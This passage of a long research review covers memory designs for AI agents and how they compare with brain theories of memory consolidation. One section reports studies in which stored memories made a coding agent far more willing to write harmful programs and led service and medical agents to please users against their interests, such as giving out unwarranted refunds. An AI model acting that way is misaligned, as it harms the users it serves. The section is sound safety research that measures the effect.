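| Fact store that overwrites old values | 75–100 | 0.66 |
| Fact store and vector search | 50–80 | 1.11 |

Vector search returned old and new values together without showing which was current. Adding vector search to the fact store made the results worse, because it brought back values the store had already replaced. The full history was reliable because its order showed which value came last, but it gave the least improvement for the money. Its cost also grows with every session, and these sequences had only four to six.

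How well a memory design was implemented mattered as much as the design itself. An early summariser that only cut off old text scored between 0 and 15% on changed facts, while one that used a language model scored 70% or more. In IT operations, success on tasks that combined several facts fell from 100% to 40% when a language model replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts. A poor score for one fact store or one summariser is therefore weak evidence against the whole approach.

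### Full histories against memory systems

On Continual Learning Bench, a system that kept the whole conversation in its context window had the highest gain. The notepad in the table is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it works. Claude Code also keeps one long conversation but compresses it as it grows.

| System | Model | Gain, in percent | Cost per run, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
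| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

Mem0 matched the full history with the same model at the same cost, so a memory system doesn't necessarily do worse than keeping the full history. ACE cost more than three times as much and gained less than half as much. The margins of error range from about 3 to 9 points, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

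The best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that contradicted it. In epidemiology, no system learned much, apparently because all of them followed misleading correlations.

Asawa and colleagues also separated two kinds of gain. One is doing well on the first task after the environment changes, which requires carrying over what is still true. The other is improving between changes. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 did best right after a change, while full histories and Claude Code improved most between changes. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing. An agent in a changing workplace might therefore benefit from notes even if a full history has the higher total gain.

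The streams contain only tens of tasks, so they favor full histories more than a year of an agent's logs would. Anthropic's study also suggests that newer models write better notes, so the notepad results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may already understate how much notes can help.

### When rewriting makes notes worse than the logs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation under conditions that should have made it easy. They chose 19 ARC puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then went through the same puzzles one by one, given the correct solution to each, and updated its notes after every puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated updating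 must have caused the drop.

An agent would probably score slightly lower on any second attempt at puzzles chosen because it had solved them all. But in a larger experiment with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy with the notes also fell, from 55.1% after one round of consolidation to 38.5% after ten.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the updating hurts performance by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes. The table shows accuracy on their puzzles after 400 updates.

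| How the notes change | Accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites existing notes | 43.2 |
| It only adds notes and sees the old ones while writing | 50.0 |
| It adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0 |
| It only adds notes and can't see the old ones | 70.0 |
| It keeps the raw records and writes no notes | 76.6 |

Editing old notes hurt performance, and so did letting them influence new ones, but deleting notes helped. Even the best way of writing notes worked less well than using the raw records, because the model left out some information the first time it summarised them.

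The logs also did well in other environments. Zhang and colleagues tested models on household tasks and on tasks with simulated phone apps, giving them either all their raw logs or notes made by one of several methods, including ACE and Agent Workflow Memory. Models did better with the logs than with any kind of notes in five of seven combinations of model and environment, and ACE was best in the other two. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on household tasks, for example, was 54% without memory, between 58% and 85% with notes, and 90% with the logs.

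Stronger models don't escape the problem. Here each model ran a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its notes as it liked.

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Measuring the decline from each model's best result exaggerates it, because any peak is partly due to chance. But two of the four models ended well below where they started, one ended where it started, and only Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain.

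The notes went wrong in three ways. The model grouped experiences that had little in common, especially when consolidating a mixed batch. It left out when a lesson applies, so a lesson about moving an object interfered with tasks where the agent had to clean the object first. And when the same few puzzles kept returning, it wrote notes that fitted those puzzles but failed on slight variations. Even one bad note can lower an agent's success rate. In a simulated web shop, deleting a single procedure raised the success rate because it had kept the agent clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now".

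*AMBER* (2026) reports a similar loss within single web tasks. When an agent overwrote its memory at every step, an error message from the website was still in memory two steps later in only 26% of cases, and five steps later in fewer than 1%. After a website rejected an action, such an agent repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for an agent that only added to its memory.

These results are stronger evidence against frequent rewriting than against consolidation itself. Mishra and Mishra's summaries held up well, but they went through only a few rewrites. Auto-Dreamer, which waits for about ten sessions and can reread the original logs, improved results on science tasks. Zhang and colleagues themselves expect that agents will eventually need abstraction, because raw histories grow without limit. When they let agents choose, the agents kept mostly raw records and did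 better than agents that had to consolidate after every batch.

Notes are also easier to correct if an agent can test them. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that compressed 2,416 memory entries into 106 rules written in prose. It could not test those rules against its record of the game. A later version wrote its rules as small programs, so it could replay the recorded moves and see where a rule gave the wrong result.

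### Returning tasks and new ones

An agent can get better at tasks it has met before without getting better at new ones. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures these two kinds of improvement separately. It takes 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest of the ARC puzzle sets, and presents each rule eight times, with a new grid each time and often after a long gap. The agent receives a one-unit penalty for each wrong answer and each worked example it requests, and the penalty for an unsolved puzzle is 16 units. After the 200 puzzles, the agent's memory is frozen and it takes two tests, one on the same 25 rules and one on 100 new ones.

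The score is the percentage of this cost that an agent saves compared with the same agent after its memory is wiped. If an agent uses 4 units on a puzzle without its memory and 1 unit with it, the score is 75%. The table gives the scores for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a stronger one, GLM-5.3 Flash.

| What the agent keeps | Qwen, same rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, same rules | GLM, new rules |
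|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examples it paid for | 37 | −1 | 44 | −2 |
| A tested program for each rule | 65 | 3 | 81 | 5 |
| Its own notes | −1 | −1 | 12 | 0 |
| Its own notes, with expert instructions | 3 | About 0 | 74 | 7 |
| Weights trained on the stronger model's answers | 57 | 29 | – | – |

The first row is a control in which software stores all the examples the agent has bought and shows them again for free, without learning from them. Both models saved far more this way than with their own notes, which they kept in an agent framework called prime-agent. GLM's notes saved an average of 25% over three runs, still well below the 44% from stored examples.

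GLM had written down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the framework showed it only six notes at a time and selected them before it had any information about which puzzle was coming. As a result, the right rule reached the model on only 40 of 154 returns. The failure was in the search, the second of the four steps, so better-written notes couldn't have fixed it.

Two other frameworks failed for different reasons. One loaded general advice that made no difference, and the other never moved anything into long-term memory. But when Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, store it and reuse it, GLM saved 74%. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, saved 62% to 72% in all three frameworks. Much of the poor performance on returning tasks therefore came from what the agents chose to store and what they were shown, not from a limit on what notes can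 do.

On new rules, only training helped, and none of the notes or programs saved a measurable amount, even though the new puzzles used the same basic operations as the old ones. Lenton and colleagues let Qwen play and trained an adapter to give the answers that GLM would have given in the same situations. Before training, Qwen solved between 13 and 26 of the 100 new puzzles, depending on the run. Expert instructions raised this to between 22 and 33, and training raised it to between 47 and 52. Qwen partly learned how to operate the framework, but after training it also solved more than the 31 puzzles it had solved in a simpler setup without the framework.

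The stronger teacher alone doesn't explain the difference. In another condition, GLM wrote the notes and programs and Qwen used them. When both had the expert instructions, Qwen saved 34% on familiar rules but nothing measurable on new ones. GLM therefore passed on more through weights than through text. This fits the memo argument that some skills need a change in the model.

The experiment's score counts feedback but not computation, so it doesn't show which method needs less computation. The training needed a better model to imitate. Lenton and colleagues tried to train without one, including by self-distillation, but failed. An agent that already uses the best available model has no better model to imitate. Most of the runs used fairly small models, and notes might help a frontier model more on new puzzles. No one has yet run this kind of test on Google's Sleep method or most other ways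 of training weights.

An agent can lose skills even when its model's weights are frozen. Some coding agents improve by rewriting the instructions and tools around the model. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) let such agents adapt first to one set of tasks and then to another. Performance on the first set fell in almost every case. After adapting to SWT-Bench, which tests writing software tests, the agents could solve hardly any problems from SWE-Bench, which tests bug fixing. Forgetting seemed worse when the two sets of tasks were less alike. This is much like catastrophic forgetting, except that the agents overwrote text and code instead of weights.

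### Outdated notes

An agent's notes can become outdated as facts change. In the test that Bronsdon cites, once facts had reversed, an agent that only added notes did worse than an agent without memory, which had no outdated notes to mislead it.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much outdated versions of a fact can reduce a model's accuracy. Qwen2.5, an older model, answered 19 of 100 questions correctly with no history, 37 with the full history, and 97 when it saw only the one statement that was still true. The prompts differed slightly, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that. The model could easily use the right statement when it saw it alone, but with the full history it failed because it couldn't tell that statement from the outdated ones.

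Long histories make it harder for agents to keep track of facts that change. In *Supersede* (2026), an agent with a 300-character memory answered questions about such facts. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to about 48. Giving it 24 times as much memory didn't improve its accuracy on the long history, although that test had only 25 questions. *Ground Truth First* (2026) found that the ranking of different memory designs reversed as histories grew longer, so testing on short histories can lead developers to choose the wrong design for long ones.

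Consolidation can also cause errors because a general note may rest on a fact that has since changed. Suppose the software team moves to a database that can't lock. Someone corrects the entry about which database the team uses, but the rule about releasing locks stays in the store. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested such cases with 462 questions. Accuracy was 90.7% when the original fact had been corrected but the outdated conclusion was still in memory. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%, and replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length raised it to 99.1%, so the outdated content lowered accuracy, rather than the extra text.

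A model can remove outdated facts from the store, but it can also delete too much. In one method tested in *StaleBench* (2026), a model looks at the five stored facts closest to each new statement and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. With this method, only 1.3% of answers were outdated. But for 13.3% of facts, a search no longer returned any version, because the model had also deleted facts that the new statement didn't affect.

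*MoM* (2026) recommends keeping an old value as a record of where the current one came from, but not leaving both active. A system that overwrites the old value can't recover if the new one turns out to be wrong. How a system presents old values also affects accuracy. In *Ground Truth First*, a store that returned each version of a fact as a separate entry led to 72 correct answers out of 81, and one that returned the fact's history as running text led to 79.

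Commercial memory systems have done badly on the part of MemoryAgentBench that tests changing facts. *Ground Truth First* cites scores of 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep on questions that require a single fact. These scores may not mean that the systems lack a deep ability to revise beliefs, because the test's instructions tell them to use the newest fact. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing their scores with those of a program that learns nothing and always takes the latest statement. If such a program does well, the test mostly measures whether a system can keep track of which statement is newest.

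### How memory can weaken safe behaviour

Memory can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful programs, without changing the model's weights. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context window. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

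The strategies came from fixing bugs, so nobody had planted anything malicious in them. They may have made the agent treat every request as a coding problem. But the comparison is with an empty memory, so the effect could come from putting any long text about coding before the request, rather than from the content of the strategies.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from success. Shao and colleagues tested an agent every ten rounds during a 100-round customer service simulation. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, it gave refunds to please customers, including some who hadn't asked for one. The coding agent could make the same kind of mistake if it once skipped a backup, the deployment succeeded, and its notes recorded only the success.

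To compare models, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of this kind, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, reassuring patients had earned good ratings, and the agent then told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models chose the action that had worked before over the user's interests in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the histories. The results show that the weakness exists, but they don't measure how often it causes harm in practice, because the histories were designed to provoke this mistake. The models tested are also more than a year old.

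Training the weights carries a similar risk. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained on tasks the models had generated themselves, and all of them became less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in the models they tracked over time, whereas a single event in memory was enough to make the customer-service agent less safe.

A simple instruction helped in part. When the researchers told the coding agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Unsafe choices in the tempting histories fell on average from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both results were still far from those of an agent without memory. Emptying the memory store would restore that agent's behaviour, but it would also erase everything else the agent had learned.

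## Where does the comparison with the brain break down?

Brain-inspired agent designs usually start from one account of consolidation, in which the hippocampus stores the memory of an event temporarily before the neocortex takes it over. Neuroscientists have argued about that account since the 1990s. Agents also have no part that clearly corresponds to the hippocampus or the neocortex, and they can do several things that no brain can. The comparison has produced useful ideas, but a design's resemblance to the brain is not evidence that it works.

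### Does the hippocampus ever hand over a memory?

The standard account, which CLS theory broadly shares, is that replay strengthens connections in the neocortex until the neocortex can recall an event without the hippocampus. In *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) conclude that the evidence contradicts all the assumptions they list behind this account: that every memory, whether of an event or a fact, needs the hippocampus only for a limited time; that a memory of an event keeps its detail after the neocortex takes over; and that the process runs in one direction and eventually ends. They are not neutral, since Moscovitch co-founded the main rival theory. They do cite Squire and others who disagree.

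The standard account rests largely on patients who lost recent memories and kept old ones, as H.M. was first reported to have done. But when researchers later retested him, he could hardly retrieve the details of any event, recent or remote, while his general knowledge from the same periods was relatively intact. Yonelinas, Ranganath and colleagues (2019), in *A contextual binding theory of episodic memory*, also compared published cases of damage limited to the hippocampus. Most of these patients performed normally on tests of famous faces and public events. Losses were more common on tests of memory for their own lives, and tended to affect recent and remote events alike. A few patients did lose mainly recent memories, but the affected period ranged from a few years to well over 15.

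Multiple trace theory, which Nadel and Moscovitch proposed in 1997, fits this pattern better. It holds that episodic memories always depend on the hippocampus, and that only semantic knowledge becomes independent of it. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* explains that, in this theory, the brain adds another trace of an event in both the hippocampus and the neocortex each time a person recalls it. If the hippocampus is damaged, the person may still know some facts about the event, much as K.C. knew that he had spent time at the cottage.

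Most imaging studies find the hippocampus about equally active when people recall recent and remote events, including studies that accounted for how vivid the memories were. But *Concept Cells* also cites studies in which hippocampal activity fell and neocortical activity rose as memories aged. A minority of studies report that memories of events can seem just as rich without the hippocampus, though Moscovitch and Gilboa suspect that those studies measured richness poorly.

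Animal experiments don't settle the matter either. When rats have to remember exactly where a platform is hidden under water, hippocampal damage destroys old and new memories equally. In experiments on rats' fear of a box where they had received shocks, some laboratories found the gradient that Kim and Fanselow reported, and others found equal losses. According to *Coordinated hippocampal-thalamic-cortical communication crucial for engram dynamics underneath systems consolidation*, such conflicting results are the main reason there are so many theories.

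### Detail, gist and reconsolidation

Multiple trace theory later developed into trace transformation theory, which divides memory more finely into detailed memories, gists and schemas. A detailed memory of a birthday party might include the cake and what the guests wore. The gist is only that Sam brought out the cake, and a schema covers what usually happens at birthday parties. These versions can exist side by side from the start, and which one a person uses depends on the task as well as on the memory's age. Recalling vivid detail always requires the hippocampus.

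On this view, how detailed a memory is matters more than whether it is episodic or semantic. Sufficiently sensitive tests show that patients with damage in and around the hippocampus also have a poorer vocabulary and less specific knowledge of geography and famous people. This finding fits poorly with agent designs that assign events to a "hippocampus" and facts to a "neocortex".

Consolidation can also run backwards. Recalling a memory can make it unstable again, and the brain then has to restabilise it, which is called reconsolidation. In an experiment by Winocur and colleagues, rats' memory of a place no longer depended on the hippocampus, and the rats no longer distinguished that place from others. After they returned to the original setting, the memory became specific again, and there were signs that the hippocampus was involved again.

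Recalling a memory can make it open to change, a process called reconsolidation, whereas reading a file leaves it unchanged. Auto-Dreamer does something similar to reconsolidation when it makes recently retrieved notes available for rewriting, but only because its designers programmed it to. They could also keep the old version of every note, which a brain can't do.

### Forgetting without transfer

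Yonelinas and colleagues reject systems consolidation altogether. In their contextual binding theory, the hippocampus links each item to the context in which a person encountered it. Context changes gradually as the person's surroundings and thoughts change. They argue that people forget an event mainly because memories of other events with similar contexts interfere with the memory of it.

In 1900, Müller and Pilzecker reported that new material disrupts a memory most when it follows soon after learning. Supporters of consolidation concluded that the new material interrupts consolidation while it is still under way. Yonelinas and colleagues reply that material learned soon afterwards interferes more because it shares more of the original context. Their explanation also covers interference from material learned just before, when there was nothing yet to consolidate.

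They also attribute the benefit of sleep to less interference, because a sleeper takes in little that could interfere with what was just learned. In an experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach, people who slept for an hour after learning recalled 71% of the material, and those who stayed awake recalled 46%. A transfer that takes years could hardly explain this difference after an hour. A nap before learning helps too. If the hippocampus consolidates memories during sleep, patients without one should forget unusually fast from one day to the next. But when H.M. had enough time to learn the material, he forgot it at a normal rate over a week in one study and over six months in another.

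Some of the newer evidence for consolidation also fits contextual binding theory. *Does sleep benefit source memory?* (2024) found that sleep helped people remember where an item had appeared, and presents this as support for consolidation during sleep, but contextual binding theory also predicts that sleep should especially help memory for context. Yonelinas, Ranganath and colleagues note in *Reply to ‘Active and effective replay’* (2019) that the experiments in which researchers interrupted ripples in rats are not decisive either, because they don't show that the interruption blocked a transfer.

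### A cortical trace from the first day

In *Engrams and circuits crucial for systems consolidation of a memory* (2017), Kitamura, Ogawa and colleagues gave mice electric shocks in a chamber and labelled the neurons active at the time, including some in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the neocortex. Returning the mice to the chamber the next day did not preferentially reactivate these prefrontal neurons, and silencing them did not affect the mice's fear. But when the researchers switched the neurons on with light, the mice froze, even in a harmless chamber. The neocortex already held a trace of the event, but ordinary cues could not yet activate it.

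Within two weeks, the chamber had begun to reactivate the prefrontal neurons, and silencing them now impaired recall. The prefrontal neurons matured only if the labelled neurons in the hippocampus could send signals during that time. By contrast, the chamber reactivated the hippocampal neurons on day 2 but not on day 13, although activating them with light could still make the mice freeze on day 15.

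This supports half of the standard account. The memory came to rely on the neocortex, with help from the hippocampus, but the hippocampus did not send a finished record to an empty neocortex. Contextual binding theory has no obvious role for the weeks of maturation. Trace transformation theory also has difficulty, because the old memory was still specific to the correct chamber. Kitamura and colleagues don't know whether the silent hippocampal neurons eventually lose the memory or still contribute details. The experiment covers only fear in mice over about three weeks. *Long‐Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood*, a later review, adds that the hippocampal trace keeps changing too, recruiting more neurons in the week after learning.

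The standard account, multiple trace theory and trace transformation theory may be compatible. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* (2021) describes a circuit model in which memories normally move to faster, more direct pathways. In the model, a memory stays dependent on the hippocampus for life if something limits this transfer. The paper presents the model as consistent with all three theories.

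For a developer deciding what to do with an agent's logs, the theories suggest different policies:

| Theory | What happens to a detailed memory | Closest policy for an agent's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | The neocortex takes it over | Delete logs after consolidation |
| Multiple trace | The hippocampus keeps it | Keep logs permanently |
| Trace transformation | It coexists with more general versions | Keep logs and notes, and search whichever suits the task |
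| Contextual binding | The hippocampus keeps it, but similar events interfere | Keep logs, and record enough context to tell them apart |

A developer could therefore find a theory of the brain to justify almost any memory policy. The experiments in which agents did better with raw logs than with rewritten notes are a better guide, and they would be just as relevant if the standard account of consolidation in the brain were correct.

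### When recall is reconstruction

In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess give a different account of what consolidation produces. In their model, the hippocampus memorises each event after one exposure and replays it to train a generative network, which learns to recreate events from a few underlying features. To recall an event is then to generate it again. After the network was trained this way on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the 4s it recalled resembled one another more than the originals had, because it had made each one more like a typical 4.

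People make similar errors. They remember an unusually close view of a scene as wider than it was, and after studying a list such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", many recall the word "sleep", which was not on it. The model reproduces both effects. In an extended version, the hippocampus stores only a general description of an event and the details that the generative network failed to predict. Raising the threshold for what counts as unpredicted saves space but makes recall more stereotyped. In the model, as in multiple trace theory, facts survive the loss of the hippocampal region, but turning them back into an experience requires that region.

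In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, Spens and Burgess (2026) replaced the generative network with a language model, Mistral 7B, and the images with short stories. They saved a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium as a single vector for the gist, plus the surprising detail that she took a nap on the way. When the model recalled the story, it added that her favourite part was the shark tank. Consolidation trains the language model on such reconstructions instead of the original stories, so errors from both stages add up. In another test, they trained versions of the model on different subjects before each learned a Native American tale about a battle. The version trained on sports articles recalled that the men played football.

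A coding agent that learned from its own summaries might "remember" that a test run locked the database on Thursday, because test runs are the usual cause, when a colleague's script actually did it. People live with such errors because the brain can't store everything. *Optimal forgetting* (2020) argues that a memory with limited space should keep the features that best explain and predict experience, and fill in the rest when needed. An agent can keep the log, so it doesn't have to fill in the details this way.

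### Which part of an agent is the hippocampus?

Researchers match the parts of an AI system to the brain differently, depending on what they want to explain or build. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's weights to the neocortex, searchable stores to the hippocampus, and the memory an agent uses for planning to the prefrontal cortex. Spens and Burgess agree on the first two but compare the context window to working memory. The prefrontal cortex is an odd choice for a third system separate from long-term storage, because it is part of the neocortex and was where the older memory matured in Kitamura and colleagues' mice.

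Other designs put the fast and slow learners in different places:

| Design | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues; Spens and Burgess | External store | Weights |
| Auto-Dreamer | A model that writes notes after each session | A model that rewrites the notes later |
| Google's Sleep method | Weights that update often | Weights that update rarely |

Auto-Dreamer keeps a general rule about locks in the same store as the notes it came from. Jia and colleagues map this store to the hippocampus, but under CLS theory the rule would be in the neocortex.

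One way to test the comparison is to remove the part of an agent's memory that is supposed to match the hippocampus, then compare the result with a patient who has hippocampal damage. Emptying Auto-Dreamer's store removes every lesson, old or new, specific or general, whereas H.M. kept much of what he had known before his operation. CLAM comes closer, because it can still answer some questions from its adapter without the episodic buffer. But there is no particular reason for the adapter to preserve older sessions better than recent ones, so CLAM wouldn't show the gradient that the standard account predicts.

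When BMAM's developers removed its "hippocampus", they also removed all its stored episodes, so the drop in accuracy is no evidence for the mapping.

### What an agent can do that a brain cannot

Storage is the clearest difference. If a coding agent wrote 100,000 tokens a day, ten years of logs would come to 365 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 gigabytes of text. They would fit on a memory card, and every word would stay exactly as the agent wrote it. But a model with a context window of a million tokens would have to fill it 365 times to read everything. The agent therefore has reason to compress its logs mainly so that it can find and read what it needs, rather than to save space. It can do this with an index or a summary and still keep the original.

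An agent's model has also learned an enormous amount before the agent has any experience of its own, whereas in CLS theory the neocortex builds up its knowledge from experience, much of it through replay from the hippocampus. On an agent's first day, its model can already explain what a database lock is. The information it lacks is mostly local and arbitrary, such as who is on call or which script the team runs on Thursdays. The reasoning of Sun and colleagues implies that much of this shouldn't go into a slow learner at all. The difference from people is smaller than it looks, because people can also learn a great deal about the world without a normal record of their own lives. Moscovitch and Gilboa cite patients whose hippocampal region was damaged around birth and who, despite poor memory for events, acquired enough general knowledge to complete at least high school.

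A third difference is how much a language model can work out from text in its context window. Spens and Burgess trained a small language model on routes through 100,000 imaginary grids and then tested it on new ones. One stored memory might be that going east from *ab* leads to *cd*, and south from there to *ef*, and another that going west from *ef* leads to *gh*. With both memories in its context, the model could infer that *ab* lies north of *gh*. The model and the memory store each did worse alone. The model had needed long training to learn how grids work, but it could combine these two memories without consolidating them.

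An agent can read 50 logs together and compare them, so it can postpone generalising until it receives the question. This makes early consolidation less urgent. People can attend to only about four items at once, even if they can keep somewhat more in mind. Kumaran and McClelland's model of the hippocampus also combines separate records during recall, but on a much smaller scale than an agent can.

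Copying has no counterpart in the brain. If one coding agent learns the rule about locks, a company can give the same note or adapter to a thousand others within hours. Developers can also test an update on a copy and discard it if old abilities get worse. SEAL and Auto-Dreamer depend on this, since both try several versions of an update and learn from the best. A brain can't return to an earlier state, so it has more reason to change slowly. Copying also spreads mistakes just as efficiently, including any malicious instruction in the note.

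An agent can replay any experience as often as its owner will pay for. In animals and people, researchers have reliably observed reactivation only for about an hour after learning, according to Yonelinas and colleagues. Reactivation also happens while people are awake, even during demanding arithmetic, so the brain doesn't need sleep for replay. An agent's "sleep" is only a convenient time to run a program, and a second computer could run it while the agent works. But more replay isn't always better. With too much replay, Sun and colleagues' student network began to learn noise, and GPT-5.4's notes got worse with repeated rewriting.

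When Spens and Burgess trained their language model on new stories, it forgot the old ones faster than they would expect people to. They take this as a sign that the brain has ways of protecting old knowledge that language models lack.

### Keys and values in brains and machines

The strongest argument for taking the comparison seriously concerns how memories are found. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that brains and machines have arrived at a similar solution. A key-value memory stores two things for each item: a key, which serves to find it, and a value, which is its content. A book's index works like this, because it helps readers find a subject without explaining it. Given a query $q$, the memory returns

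$$\hat{v} = \sum_n \alpha_n v_n, \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_n}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_m}}$$

Here $k_n$ and $v_n$ are the key and value of item $n$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the best match dominates. Transformer attention has this form.

The coding agent's failed search shows why separate keys are useful. Its vector store computed each note's key from the note's wording, so Thursday's timeout matched an old note about a slow network (0.77) better than Monday's note about the lock (0.48). Suppose the software instead learned the key (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) for Monday's note, to reflect the situations where the note had been useful, and left the text unchanged. The match with Thursday's error message would rise to 0.87, and the search would return the right note first.

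With $\beta = 1$, the memory would still return a blend of 53% of Monday's note and 47% of the other, while raising $\beta$ to 20 changes the shares to 89% and 11%. This sharpening has a similar purpose to pattern separation in the hippocampus. If the memory returned only the best match, a small error in the query could bring back entirely the wrong memory, although this approach would be ideal if queries were perfect.

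Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain keeps keys in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and values in the neocortex. Applied to a vector store, this gives another mapping, in which the vectors correspond to the hippocampus and the text of the notes to the neocortex. They also argue that the main limit on human memory is retrieval, not storage, and that there is no decisive evidence that the brain ever permanently loses what it has stored. The silent neurons in Kitamura and colleagues' mice fit this view, since light could still trigger a memory through them when the chamber no longer could. If this view is right, retrieval is the main problem for both brains and agents.

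The same mathematics weakens the contrast between weights and stores. Take a linear layer, a basic component of neural networks, that starts with weights $W_0$ and trains on inputs $x_1$ to $x_N$. Its output for a new input $x$ equals

$$y = xW_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N}(x\cdot x_n)\,e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the correction that the layer received for input $x_n$. Each past input acts as a key and each correction as a value. In this sense the layer never erases an example, although later ones can make it inaccessible. In practice, though, training adds all the corrections together, so nobody can pick out Thursday's and delete it.

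How neurons would implement such a memory is an open question, as Gershman and colleagues say. Engineers can use separate keys without answering it, since book indexes have long used the same idea.

### Testing whether a biological detail helps

Many researchers who borrow from neuroscience claim much less than their terminology suggests. Auto-Dreamer uses CLS theory only as a design principle, and Spens and Burgess write that they "do not argue that modern LLMs mirror the brain". Han and colleagues use terms such as "episodic" and "consolidation" purely as vocabulary. They warn that compressing and deleting records are policy choices, not equivalents of sleep, and that describing a system as learning from surprise can hide its need for explicit checks and a way to undo mistakes.

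This modest position doesn't depend on how neuroscientists settle their disputes, because replay helps networks whether or not the hippocampus works that way. But on this view, a design's resemblance to the brain is not evidence that it works, so it has to be tested like any other design.

To show that a biological detail helps, researchers would have to compare it with a simpler alternative that uses the same amount of compute. Suppose a developer thinks an agent should replay surprising sessions more often, as the brain may do. One copy of the agent would choose sessions by surprise, another at random, and a third by a simple rule that needs no neuroscience, such as replaying every failed deployment. All three would replay the same number of tokens with the same model, and the developer would compare their performance on later deployments over several runs. If choosing by surprise beat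 choosing at random but not the simple rule, selective replay would have helped, but imitating the brain would have added nothing beyond the simple rule.

Some existing experiments come close to testing whether details modeled on the brain help an agent get better at its work, but they measured only how well a system answers questions about text. EM-LLM's surprise-based boundaries brought only a small average gain over InfLLM's fixed blocks, and Microsoft's human-inspired memory did no better than plain vector search on long conversations.
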